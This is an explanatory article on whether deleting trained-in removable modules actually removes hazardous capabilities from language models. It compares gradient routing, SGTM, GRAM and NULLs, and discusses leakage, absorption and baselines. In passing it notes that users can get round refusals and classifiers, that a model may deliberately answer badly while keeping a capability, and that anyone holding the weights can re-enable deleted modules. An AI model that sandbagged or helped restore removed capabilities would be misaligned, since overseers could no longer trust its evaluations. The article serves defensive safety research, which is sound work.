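# Verifying that deleting part of a language model has removed a hazardous capability

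## What is deleted from the model, and what would it mean for the capability to be gone?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on very large collections of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and it learns much of what they contain, including virology and methods of breaking into computers. Some of this knowledge is dual-use. For example, what helps a laboratory make a vaccine overlaps with what someone would need to make a dangerous virus. The usual safeguards are refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers. Neither changes what the model has stored, and a determined user can sometimes get round both. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post for general readers by the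 AI company Anthropic, gives these limitations as the reason for trying to control the stored knowledge itself.

The most direct way to keep a hazardous capability out of a model is data filtering, which removes the hazardous text from the corpus before training. Filtering needs a classifier that finds nearly all of that text, and it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer who wants to offer virology capabilities to a vetted biosecurity laboratory but withhold them from everyone else therefore has to train two models. Since 2024, several research groups have instead trained a model on the hazardous text too, using a procedure that steers what the model learns from that text into a marked part of the network, the removable module. The developer can later delete this module or set it to zero, which researchers call ablation, leaving the ablated model. It is much harder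 to establish that the hazardous capability is gone than to check that the module is gone.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it based on what it already contains. Each layer has two components. The attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, for example from a name to a pronoun that refers to it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately, using simple units called neurons. One matrix determines how strongly each neuron responds to the incoming list, and another determines what each neuron adds to the list when it responds.

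The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text. Ablation removes weights, while a researcher looking inside a running model reads activations.

Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After the model makes its predictions (the forward pass), the training program works backwards through the network (the backward pass) to compute the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. An optimiser then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is the same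 process applied to a finished model, usually with far less text.

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. What the model learns from a virology paper is therefore scattered through the network and mixed with everything else, so nobody can identify the weights that hold it.

### Four ways to build a removable module

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed to control which weights each piece of training text may change. Their method intervenes in the backward pass. Let $L$ be the loss and $v$ any intermediate quantity in the network, such as the activation of one neuron. Backpropagation computes the gradient at $v$ from the gradients at the quantities $u$ that depend directly on $v$, and gradient routing inserts a factor $\alpha$ for each connection:

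$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

When every $\alpha$ equals 1, this is ordinary training. A factor of 0 stops the learning signal at that connection, and a negative factor reverses it. The developer can choose different factors for different texts or tokens. The factors confine the learning but don't change the forward pass, so the whole network is still used for every prediction.

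Cloud and colleagues built a procedure called **Expand-Route-Ablate** on this idea. They tested it on a 28-million-weight model trained on simple children's stories. The forget data, meaning the text whose effect they wanted to be able to remove, were the fifth of the stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands. The other stories were the retain data. They first added 64 new MLP neurons, with random starting weights, to each of the first five of the model's eight layers, then trained the model from scratch with routing. On tokens typical of the forget stories, the new neurons received the full gradient, while the original neurons in those five layers received it multiplied by a smaller factor. For "tree", which occurs only in forget stories, the factor was −0.75. For "bird", which is about four times as common in forget stories as elsewhere, their formula gives roughly 0.27, and for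 a word like "the" it is close to 1. After training, they deleted the new neurons and fine-tuned the rest of the model on 64 retain stories, usually for one or two steps, to repair the damage.

The negative factor trains the original neurons to become worse at predicting "tree" while the new ones become better. Cloud and colleagues worried that the two groups might counteract each other, and that this, rather than the confinement of knowledge, could explain why the model did badly on forget stories after ablation. Their preliminary measurements, which covered words they had not routed, did not support this explanation. In a larger model with 0.7 billion weights, they used a factor of practically zero and routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "influenza", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

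**Selective Gradient Masking**, or SGTM, comes from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves part of the network in every layer. In their model of 254 million weights, which trained on the English Wikipedia with biology articles as forget data, the removable module consisted of one attention head out of 32 and 64 MLP neurons out of 4,096 in each of 16 layers. For a neuron, this covers both the weights that feed into it and the weights that carry its output onwards. Shilov and colleagues sort the training text into three groups, with a separate group for text that the classifier is unsure about, and treat each differently:

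| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Does the removable module change? | Do the remaining weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Normal | Gradients of the remaining weights set to zero | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled data | Normal | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled retain data | Removable module set to zero | Normal | No | Yes |

Training on the labelled retain data adjusts the remaining weights to work without the removable module, so that deleting the module does less harm. Only a sample of the retain data needs labels. The Wikipedia experiment labelled 10% of the non-biology text as retain data and treated the other 90% as unlabelled. After training, the developer sets the module's weights to zero.

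SGTM also blocks the gradient at a different place. Cloud and colleagues applied their factors to the activations of neurons. This stops the signal on its way back to earlier layers, so weights elsewhere in the network receive altered updates. Forget data also still update the matrix that carries the neurons' output onwards, because its gradient comes from later layers. Shilov and colleagues compute all gradients normally, then set those of the weights that will be kept to zero. The updates to the removable module stay correct, and labelled forget data change nothing outside it.

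**Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules**, or GRAM, extends the idea to several removable modules in one model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the company AE Studio together with Anthropic, which has not used it in any production model. Each layer keeps a large core MLP, and next to it stand small additional MLPs, one for each hazardous domain. The output of this part of the layer is

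$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the incoming list of numbers, $E_1$ is the core MLP, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the removable modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch with the value 0 or 1. The core switch $m_1$ is always on. In their model of 800 million weights the core MLP had 6,400 neurons per layer and each of four modules (for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) had 640. Attention heads, embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and all other shared weights belong to the core.

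Three settings govern the training. The *auxiliary factor* sets how often the training program draws text from each hazardous domain. Roland and colleagues set it to 4 for Lisp and 3 for the others, and cut the general text to keep the total computation equal. The *auxiliary spread* is the probability that a batch of hazardous text updates the core weights as well as the module for that domain. For example, the core and the virology module always make predictions together on a virology batch, and the batch always updates the module. The 800-million-weight model used a spread of 0.5, so about half of these batches also updated the core. The *core robustness* is the probability that a batch of general text runs with one randomly chosen module switched on, which trains the core to work with or without a module. Its value was 0.2. Too high a value harms performance on both general text and the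 retained domains, because irrelevant modules interfere.

Anthropic describes the general weights as frozen while the model trains on dual-use text, but this is exactly true only when the auxiliary spread is zero. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Roland and colleagues describe the frequency of freezing as adjustable, with more frequent freezing giving better isolation. A higher spread makes the model more competent in the domain while the module is on, but it also puts hazardous knowledge in the general weights, which remain after the module is deleted.

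**NULLs** (Natively Unlearnable LLMs) differ more from the other designs. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, designed them to allow the removal of any one of about six million Wikipedia articles. Giving each article its own module would require far too many modules, so the articles share a pool of neurons. Each MLP in their one-billion-weight model has 500 backbone neurons, which are active on every text, and 8,000 "sink" neurons. An article's title seeds a pseudo-random number generator, which picks 100 of the 8,000 sinks. The same title always gives the same 100, so the assignments don't need to be stored. When the model trains on the article, the backbone and those 100 sinks are active, and all other sinks are off.

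This method blocks no gradients, so the backbone learns from every article, and the separation depends on the sinks learning a fact before the backbone does. When a fact occurs in only one article, the backbone receives the signal to learn it along with conflicting updates from millions of other articles. The article's sinks receive the same signal with far less interference, because each sink is active for only 100 in 8,000 articles (1.25%). The sinks therefore fit the fact first, which lowers the loss on it and removes the pressure on the backbone to store it. When many articles repeat a fact, they keep reinforcing it in the backbone, and it stays there. That is the intended result for copyright or privacy requests. But a model could assemble a hazardous capability from many sources, so the developer would have to define the whole topic as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues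 did something similar with the seven Harry Potter books, treating them as a single source among clusters of web text.

A developer can remove an article from such a model either by never running the article's combination of sinks, which leaves every weight in place, or by permanently setting those sinks to zero. In their experiments, Ghosal and colleagues use the first, milder method and switch on the sinks of the most similar other article instead. GRAM offers the same choice between switching weights off and deleting them. The choice may matter little if users reach the model only through the developer's servers, but it matters a great deal if the weights are published or stolen, because anyone with the complete file can switch the disabled weights back on.

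### Knowledge, capability and willingness

Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. This requires skill as well as knowledge. To plan an experiment with a virus, a model needs facts about the virus, but it also needs to be able to put steps in order, notice what went wrong and correct it. Having a capability is also different from being willing to use it. A model that refuses to help with a cyber-attack, or deliberately answers badly, may still have all the knowledge and skill to help.

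Cloud and colleagues draw a related distinction between capabilities and dispositions. A security researcher and a criminal hacker have largely the same skills but use them differently. Cloud and colleagues speculate that when skills overlap this much, it may be easier to confine a disposition to one part of the network than to confine a capability. However, they note that further training could change the disposition again. Someone with access to the weights could then restore the disposition the developer removed, because the model would still have the skills.

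All four training procedures sort text by topic or source, so they most directly target knowledge. General reasoning and planning skills come from the retain data, and nobody wants to delete those. The claim that ablation removes a hazardous capability therefore assumes that the task requires the deleted knowledge and that the model cannot get it another way. This assumption can fail even when ablation works perfectly, for example if a user pastes the missing knowledge into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect an SGTM model to be as vulnerable to this as a model trained on filtered data.

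### Three standards for "gone"

When researchers write that a capability is gone, they may have any of three claims in mind.

Under the *behavioural standard*, the capability is gone if no question, prompt or tool can elicit the hazardous performance from the model without changing its weights. This is close to what matters in practice, because users encounter only the model's behaviour. But testers can run only a finite number of tests, and even if the model fails all of them, a cleverer prompt might still elicit the performance.

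The *recovery standard* is met when nobody can get the information back out of the weights or activations, whether by reading them or by training the model a little further. Cloud and colleagues aim at this standard when they define robust unlearning as lacking the internal mechanisms or knowledge for a task, rather than merely performing poorly on it. Roland and colleagues likewise separate capabilities that are "truly removed" from those that are "merely suppressed". A suppressed capability is still stored but no longer shows in ordinary use.

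The *baseline standard* asks that nobody be able to tell the ablated model apart from one that never had the forget data. Ghosal and colleagues set the goal in this form: a model that behaves as if the source had not been in the corpus, with retraining from scratch as the ideal. One way to make it exact is to let $A$ be the ablated model and $B$ a never-exposed baseline, and to require for every test $T$ in some agreed set that

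$$\bigl|\Pr[T(A)=1]-\Pr[T(B)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

The requirement uses probabilities because two training runs on the same text produce different weights. Its strength depends on which tests the set contains and how small $\varepsilon$ is. It is weak if the tests only involve asking the model questions, and demanding if they also include training the model further and measuring its activations.

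A small made-up network shows how far apart the standards can lie. Its task is to say which of 1,000 invented compounds are stable. Coin tosses decided the answers, so no general chemistry helps. The early layers turn the name of a compound into a single activation $h$, which is +1 for the stable compounds and −1 for the unstable ones. One last weight $w$ turns $h$ into the probability of answering "stable":

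$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-wh}}$$

With $w=5$ the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.993. Setting $w$ to 0 lowers that probability to 0.5 for every compound, whatever the input, so the network's behaviour no longer shows any sign of the knowledge.

But $h$ is still +1 or −1. A researcher who reads it and learns from one example which sign means "stable" gets the other 999 compounds right. A single step of training also brings the answers back. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is $(p-y)h$, where $y$ is 1 for a stable compound and 0 for an unstable one. At $w=0$ this is −0.5 for both kinds of compound, so with a step size of 1, training on any one compound raises $w$ to 0.5. The right answer then has a probability of 0.62 for all the others. In a network that never had the answers, $h$ would be unrelated to the coin tosses, and about half of the other answers would still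 be wrong after the same step. The network with $w=0$ meets the behavioural standard but fails the other two.

The standards do not form a scale from weak to strong. An ablated model can meet the baseline standard and still be dangerous, because the baseline model may itself be dangerous. Ghosal and colleagues found that a model retrained without an article could still answer some questions about facts that only that article contained, presumably by inferring them from related material. Cloud and colleagues raise the possibility that a model trained without text specific to biological weapons might still learn enough from general biology to have the hazardous capability. Ablation would then have undone the effect of the forget data without removing the capability.

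The recovery standard makes little sense without a never-exposed model for comparison. Anyone with enough forget data can teach the subject to any competent model, so recovery through training counts against the ablated model only if it is faster or takes less data than in the never-exposed model. Reading activations raises the same problem. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of the handwritten digits 5 to 9, then tested it on the digits 0 to 4, which it had never processed. A decoder could rebuild the new digits from their compressed versions about as accurately as the familiar ones, because the information came from the input image rather than from past training.

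### Why ablation poses a different question from post-hoc unlearning

Post-hoc unlearning trains a finished model further until it stops showing some knowledge. One method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's internal activations on forget data towards a random direction while holding them steady on retain data. Another, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability as evenly as possible over all next tokens on forget data. Both methods train the model to respond differently to forget data, but neither requires the stored information to be removed. For the network with the 1,000 compounds, $w=0$ satisfies the MaxEnt criterion perfectly, because it gives each of the two possible answers a probability of one half. Roland and colleagues report that fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt in their 800-million-weight model, and they conclude that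 the method suppresses capabilities without removing them.

Deleting neurons from a trained model has the same difficulty, because someone first has to find the right ones. Cloud and colleagues point to earlier work in which models relearned a concept very quickly after researchers cut out the neurons that seemed to carry it. They suspect that finding the exact part of a network responsible for a task is very hard once training is over.

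With a removable module, the developer decides before training where the hazardous knowledge should go, and so knows afterwards exactly which weights to delete. Deleted weights cannot be read or retrained, so the only question left is what the remaining weights hold.

Knowing which weights are removable does not show whether deleting them removes the capability or only suppresses it. In the network with the compounds, if the removable module had contained only $w$ and the weights that compute $h$ had been outside it, deleting the whole module would still only have suppressed the capability. In all four procedures, as their designers ran them, forget data can also change the weights that remain. In Expand-Route-Ablate, the attention heads and the last three layers learn from forget stories as usual. SGTM prevents labelled forget data from changing the remaining weights, but hazardous text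 that the classifier missed can still change every weight. GRAM at a spread of 0.5 lets the core learn from half of the hazardous batches, and the backbone of a NULLs model learns from every document. Only measurement can show how much of the hazardous capability ends up in the remaining weights, an effect researchers call leakage.

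## Where could the capability survive outside the deleted part?

The capability could survive in the weights that remain after the module is deleted. Hazardous text that nobody labelled can change those weights during training, and so can labelled hazardous text if the settings let it update the shared weights part of the time. What the model learns from hazardous text can also be stored in the embeddings and attention heads that all texts use. If the module is too small, the remaining weights may learn more of the capability. How much they learn depends partly on absorption, a hypothesised effect in which the module also takes up what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text.

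### Routes into the remaining weights

Gradient routing can only steer the updates from labelled text, and labelling a whole training corpus is error-prone. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that missed 2% of the hazardous text, while only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Filtering out everything it flagged removed over 8% of the training data. Labels also tend to cover whole documents. In the Wikipedia experiment with SGTM, each article had one topic, so an article on a disease could count as medicine and still contain a lot of biology. Biology in the unlabelled articles could change every weight, while biology in articles labelled as retain data could change only the weights that ablation keeps.

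Labelled hazardous text can also leak if the developer sets GRAM's auxiliary spread above zero. Roland and colleagues varied the spread in a model with 26 million weights, trained on children's stories with four removable topics, such as alien encounters. The table gives their results as compute ratios, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss.

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics with the module on | Topics with the module off | Module off, after brief fine-tuning on the topic |
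|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

A higher spread made the model better at everything, including the topics whose modules were off. At a spread of 1, a little fine-tuning brought performance on those topics almost back to that of an ordinary model. A model trained on general stories also learns much of what it needs to predict a story about aliens, so the ratio of 0.69 at a spread of 0 is not in itself evidence of leakage. Models that never trained on the removed topics scored 0.78. Roland and colleagues chose a spread of 0.5 for their 800-million-weight model, accepting some leakage in return for more competence.

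GRAM can also leak because of how it is implemented. Large training runs usually split each batch into pieces and add up the gradients before changing any weights. If hazardous and general pieces go into the same sum, the core also receives gradients from hazardous pieces that should have changed only a module. Roland and colleagues consider this largely harmless, because the core learns from many hazardous batches anyway. They trained two models of 200 million weights and found a forget ratio of 0.70 with this mixing and 0.69 without it. But their argument would not hold for a developer who set the spread to zero and expected complete isolation.

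Embeddings and attention heads are harder to divide up, since nearly every text needs them. In GRAM they belong to the core, so a hazardous batch that updates the core changes them too. SGTM normally stops labelled forget data from updating the embeddings and all but one attention head per layer. Shilov and colleagues tested versions with less protection, in which biology text could also update the output weights of neurons and heads, or those and all the other attention weights. These versions predicted non-biology text better than standard SGTM, but at any given loss on that text, they retained more biology knowledge after ablation than either standard SGTM or models trained on filtered text.

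Another version of SGTM was meant for developers who also want to use the model with its module in place. It let biology text update the embeddings and the output weights of the MLPs, and its module had 256 neurons per layer instead of 64. Before ablation, its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with 70% of the full compute, compared with 15% for standard SGTM. After ablation, the figure was 12%, so this version retained more biology than standard SGTM (1%) or a model trained without the biology articles (5%). Shilov and colleagues also changed the module's size and the share of labelled text, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from the shared weights.

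A commenter on the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* expected the capability to leak into earlier layers through the module itself. The learning signal from a hazardous text passes backwards through the module to those layers, which could then learn to do part of the module's work. Under SGTM, this cannot happen with labelled text, because that text changes only the module. Expand-Route-Ablate limits learning only in the layers it targets, so the stories to be forgotten can still change the other layers.

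The post warns that if the module is too small to store the dangerous knowledge, the model will have to store some of it elsewhere. This seems plausible, but only if the text can change other weights. Under SGTM, the model doesn't learn whatever part of the labelled forget text doesn't fit in the module, which may be one reason standard SGTM was so poor at biology even before ablation. The excess can be stored elsewhere only if there is another route, such as unlabelled text or a spread above zero. The post reports no experiment on this, and neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues varied the module's size on its own.

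### Absorption

In several experiments, ablation worked much better than filtering with the same incomplete labels, even though unlabelled hazardous text can change every weight. Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption as the explanation. Labelled forget data first builds useful features in the module, such as neurons that respond to the names of viruses. When the model later trains on an unlabelled text about viruses, the module is switched on and those neurons already reduce the prediction error, so the gradient pushes the other weights only weakly towards learning the same thing. The unlabelled text may also strengthen the neurons in the module. NULLs depend on a similar effect, since their sinks have to learn a fact before the backbone does.

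Cloud and colleagues tested this on children's stories by leaving some of the forget stories unlabelled and treating them as retain data. Expand-Route-Ablate raised the loss on forget stories more than filtering did at every level of incomplete labelling. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives approximate rises of 0.5 for Expand-Route-Ablate and 0.3 for filtering with half of the forget stories labelled, and 0.25 and 0.15 with a quarter labelled. The model also got worse at retain stories as the routing covered more text, so some of the rise with Expand-Route-Ablate may come from general damage.

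A comparison with DEMix, an earlier modular design, supports the idea that the module has to be on when the model trains on unlabelled text. DEMix gives each domain its own MLP and runs only one of them on any given text. Unlabelled forget stories therefore trained the retain MLP, and the forget MLP took no part in predicting them. Unless every forget story had a label, removing the forget MLP lowered the loss on forget stories, because the retain MLP had learned more about them than the forget MLP had.

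Absorption also seems to extend to words related to the labelled ones. Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 303 million weights in which the word "California" could update only one chosen position in the list of numbers passed between the middle layers. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among the words most closely aligned with that position, even though only "California" had been routed there.

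Their virology experiment, which routed only 20 words, is harder to interpret. Ablation raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 but raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, so the initial damage was not specific to virology. Virology was affected more than general text only after they had repaired the model with general text and then retrained it on two virology documents. The loss on virology was then still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for general text. The virology figure was still 0.17 when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the module had evidently learned more than those words.

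Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients themselves. They trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. The removable module had one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. They then ran new stories through the finished model without blocking any gradients, as if the stories were unlabelled. For each story they computed the relative gradient norm

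$$\frac{|\nabla_\theta|}{|\theta|}$$

separately for the module and for the remaining weights. This is the size of the gradient divided by the size of the weights, which makes a small group of weights comparable with a large one.

Spanish stories produced gradients mainly in the module and English stories mainly in the remaining weights, even though nothing forced this split. The module also received much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English, as absorption predicts. The separation was much weaker in the remaining weights, where Spanish and English stories produced gradients of nearly the same size.

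Shilov and colleagues could not fully explain this. In their other runs, leaving up to 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled hardly weakened the removal of Spanish, so they had expected the unlabelled text to have little effect on the remaining weights. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For example, if a thousand stories push a weight equally hard, half up and half down, the pushes cancel, but a thousand weaker pushes in the same direction would move the weight a long way. The relative gradient norm measures only the size of each push, and Shilov and colleagues leave the direction to future work.

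The model in this test had also trained with perfect labels, so it had never learned from unlabelled Spanish text. The gradients show where in the model such text would start to change the weights once the module is fully trained. Early in training, before the module has useful features, unlabelled text might affect the remaining weights much more.

### Measuring leakage

To put a number on leakage, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM models with ordinary ones. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each predicted new Spanish stories. For any ablated SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, interpolating between the two nearest models. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the SGTM run:

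$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. With data filtering, leakage is always 1, because the model learns normally from any text the filter missed.

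Leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues also trained smaller models, down to 8 million weights, and found less leakage in the larger models at every level of missing labels. This is encouraging, but a smaller leakage ratio doesn't necessarily mean that less leaks in total. The largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so its ratio would have to be about an eighth as large to keep the equivalent number of tokens constant. All these models are also much smaller than current language models.

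The same runs give some indirect evidence about how large the module needs to be. It kept 64 neurons per layer while the layers grew from 512 neurons to 2,048, so its share fell from 12.5% to about 3%, yet leakage still went down. A small module was evidently large enough for the Spanish of simple children's stories, but virology or cyber-attack may need a much larger one.

Leakage as defined here converts loss into tokens and doesn't measure what the weights store. When the last weight of the network with the 1,000 invented compounds is set to zero, its loss is the same as that of a network that never had the answers. Its leakage would therefore be zero, even though the activation $h$ would still contain all the answers. A low value shows that the ablated model predicts the forget data badly, but the capability could still be stored in a form that the model's output doesn't use.

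The measured leakage can be too high or too low. In the bilingual experiment, labelled Spanish text could update the shared embeddings, and anything the model learned that way counts as leakage from the unlabelled text. But ablation can also leave a model with extremely low probabilities for Spanish words, which raises the loss without removing any knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons by retraining one adjustment per word in the vocabulary, but left the correction out of the leakage measurements to keep the comparison between model sizes simple. The true leakage could therefore be higher than their figures.

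### GRAM with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested incomplete labels on more realistic data, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, in a model with 400 million weights. They removed labels from half the training text. On unlabelled batches, the core and all four modules ran together, and all of them learned. To get good results, they had to shrink each module from about 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP to 1.25%, and the core to 95%.

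They compared GRAM with filtering and with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a finished model. Here the finished model had trained on general text, and each hazardous domain got its own set of matrices, which the developer can remove again. Both alternatives had to treat unlabelled hazardous text as general text. With all modules or added matrices removed, the average results over three training runs were as follows:

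| Method, with half the labels missing | Compute ratio on hazardous domains | Compute ratio on general text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | 0.85 | not stated |

GRAM removed much more and did only slightly worse on general text. This is surprising because the auxiliary spread was 0.5, so about half of the labelled hazardous batches updated the core, as did every unlabelled hazardous batch. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption, but they did not test this directly and list it as an open question.

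A ratio of 0.60 means that, after ablation, the model predicted hazardous text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. It does not mean that 60% of the virology survived, because much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and scientific style, which it can learn from general text. In a single run, a GRAM model half the size, trained with all its labels, scored 0.69 on the removed domains, so a ratio this high can occur even when no labels are missing.

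The ratio cannot show how much of the remaining performance comes from general text and how much from hazardous text that reached the core. It also averages over every word in a document. Roland and colleagues examined some sentences word by word and found that removing a module mainly hurt predictions of a few specialised terms, such as "fission" and "scission", and hardly affected the rest. If the core could still predict some of those terms, the average might barely change, even though a hazardous task could depend on them.

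## What should the ablated model be compared with?

A model trained only on general text can still predict much of a virology paper, even that "protein" often follows "viral", so a developer can't tell from an ablated model's loss on virology text alone whether any virology survived ablation. To find out, the developer needs to compare that loss with the loss of a never-exposed baseline, which is a model trained from scratch in the same way but without the forget data.

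A poor score on the forget data can also mislead. Roland and colleagues compared several methods on children's stories in a 26-million-weight model. The table gives average compute ratios over three training runs, with 90% confidence intervals for the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.766 ± 0.017 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.780 ± 0.009 |
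| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.692 ± 0.021 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.840 ± 0.061 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.257 ± 0.031 |

DEMix has the best result in the last column, but the DEMix model was just as bad at general stories, because each of its MLPs had to learn basic language from its own share of the text.

### What the baseline has to match

The baseline needs the same amount of general training as the ablated model, as the LoRA row shows. LoRA's base model trained only on general stories, so without the added matrices for a topic, it has had no training on that topic. The filtered model hasn't either, yet it scored 0.78 on the removed topics while the LoRA base scored 0.69. The LoRA base probably scored lower because it got only part of the training budget, which also shows in its lower score on general stories. The gap between these two models is about six times the gap between GRAM and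 filtering, so GRAM would seem to leak if the LoRA base were its baseline.

Size matters for the same reason. In the story experiment, the filtered models had 2,048 MLP neurons per layer. GRAM had 1,856 in the core and 192 in each module, so its MLPs were the same width as theirs with one module on and about 9% narrower with all modules off. In the 800-million-weight experiment, the core alone was as wide as an ordinary model's MLP. Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training to offset the modules' extra computation. They estimated compute as the number of tokens times active weights.

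Leaving out the forget data also frees some training compute, which the developer can use on other data or leave unused. For the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same, so the filtered models trained on more non-biology text than the ordinary model did. This gives the filtered baseline an advantage in general ability. For the bilingual stories, they dropped the Spanish and trained once through the rest. Spanish made up 718 million of the 1.2 billion tokens, so a model with perfectly filtered data trained on less than half as much text and therefore used less compute.

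The starting weights and the order of the training text also affect the final loss. A developer could reduce this noise by giving both models the same starting weights (apart from the module) and the same documents in the same order, with general text in place of each hazardous batch. Roland and colleagues varied both factors across three runs per method and averaged the results.

A single baseline may not match the ablated model in both training compute and general ability. If steering the hazardous learning into a module slows general learning, two models trained with equal compute will differ in general ability. The developer then needs a second comparison, with a baseline of equal general ability.

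### From loss to compute ratio

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because the loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They measure an ordinary model's loss on each dataset about 100 times during its training and fit a curve to the results:

$$L_i(s)=A_i\,(s+s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i}$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps, $i$ stands for the dataset, and $A_i$, $s_{0,i}$ and $\alpha_i$ are constants that the fit determines. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model reached a given loss $\ell$. The compute ratio of a model $M$ divides this number by the corresponding number for the fully trained ordinary model $M_{\text{BL}}$:

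$$\text{CR}(M,D_i)=\frac{L_i^{-1}\bigl(\ell(M,D_i)\bigr)}{L_i^{-1}\bigl(\ell(M_{\text{BL}},D_i)\bigr)}$$

For example, suppose an ordinary model's loss on virology text follows $L(s)=10\,s^{-1/8}$, where $s$ is the number of training steps. After 10,000 steps, its loss is 3.16. If an ablated model has a loss of 3.30, the ordinary model reached that loss after $(10/3.30)^8\approx 7{,}110$ steps, so the compute ratio is 0.71. If a never-exposed baseline has a loss of 3.28, its ratio is 0.75. The ablated model is then slightly worse at virology than a model that never trained on it, even though a ratio of 0.71 alone would suggest that most of the virology had survived. A loss of 4.00 would give a ratio of only 0.15, because most of the ordinary model's improvement happens in the early steps.

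On removed domains, the sensible target for the ablated model is the baseline's ratio. Roland and colleagues describe the ideal ratio as 0, but no competent model could reach that, since even the filtered models scored 0.78 on the removed story topics.

A ratio of 0.71 also doesn't quite mean that the ablated model equals an ordinary model trained on 71% of the budget. In these runs, the training steps shrink over the last 10% of training, which usually lowers the loss further. The ablated model has been through this phase, but the ordinary model's loss at 71% was measured before it. A shorter run that included this phase would probably reach the same loss with less than 71% of the budget. This matters little when comparing an ablated model with a baseline, because the same curve converts both losses.

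### GRAM and separately filtered models

For the children's stories, Roland and colleagues trained one filtered model on only the 44 general topics, and four more on the general topics plus a different one of the four removable topics. They compared these with a single GRAM model in the five corresponding settings. With the module for "Alien Encounters" on and the others off, GRAM scored 0.61 on "A Deadline or Time Limit", compared with 0.65 for the filtered model. Both scored 0.99 on the alien stories. They also gave the models the opening of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring sound before dawn. The ordinary model continued with a spaceship landing, while both the filtered model and GRAM without its alien module wrote about robots. A single prompt is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a model that lacks a topic can still write a plausible story.

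The 800-million-weight experiment used 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of the four removable domains. The general text included 160 million tokens of scientific papers on other subjects, which Roland and colleagues had converted to plain text in the same way as the hazardous papers. Without them, a filtered model might have done badly on virology papers only because it hadn't been trained on text formatted that way.

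Roland and colleagues show the scores on the removed domains only in a bar chart, and they describe GRAM and filtering as roughly equal. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues are slightly more cautious in their blog post, where they write that deleting modules removes capabilities "nearly as effectively" as never training on the data. With the virology module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology and LoRA about 0.95.

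The nearest printed scores come from single runs of models with 200 million weights, where LoRA scored 0.61 on the removed domains and GRAM scored 0.69. GRAM's higher score could mean that knowledge of those domains leaked into its core. But GRAM was also better at general text (a ratio of 0.99 against 0.94), and a better general model also predicts virology text better. A filtered model with the same general-text ratio as GRAM would have settled the question, but this comparison didn't include one.

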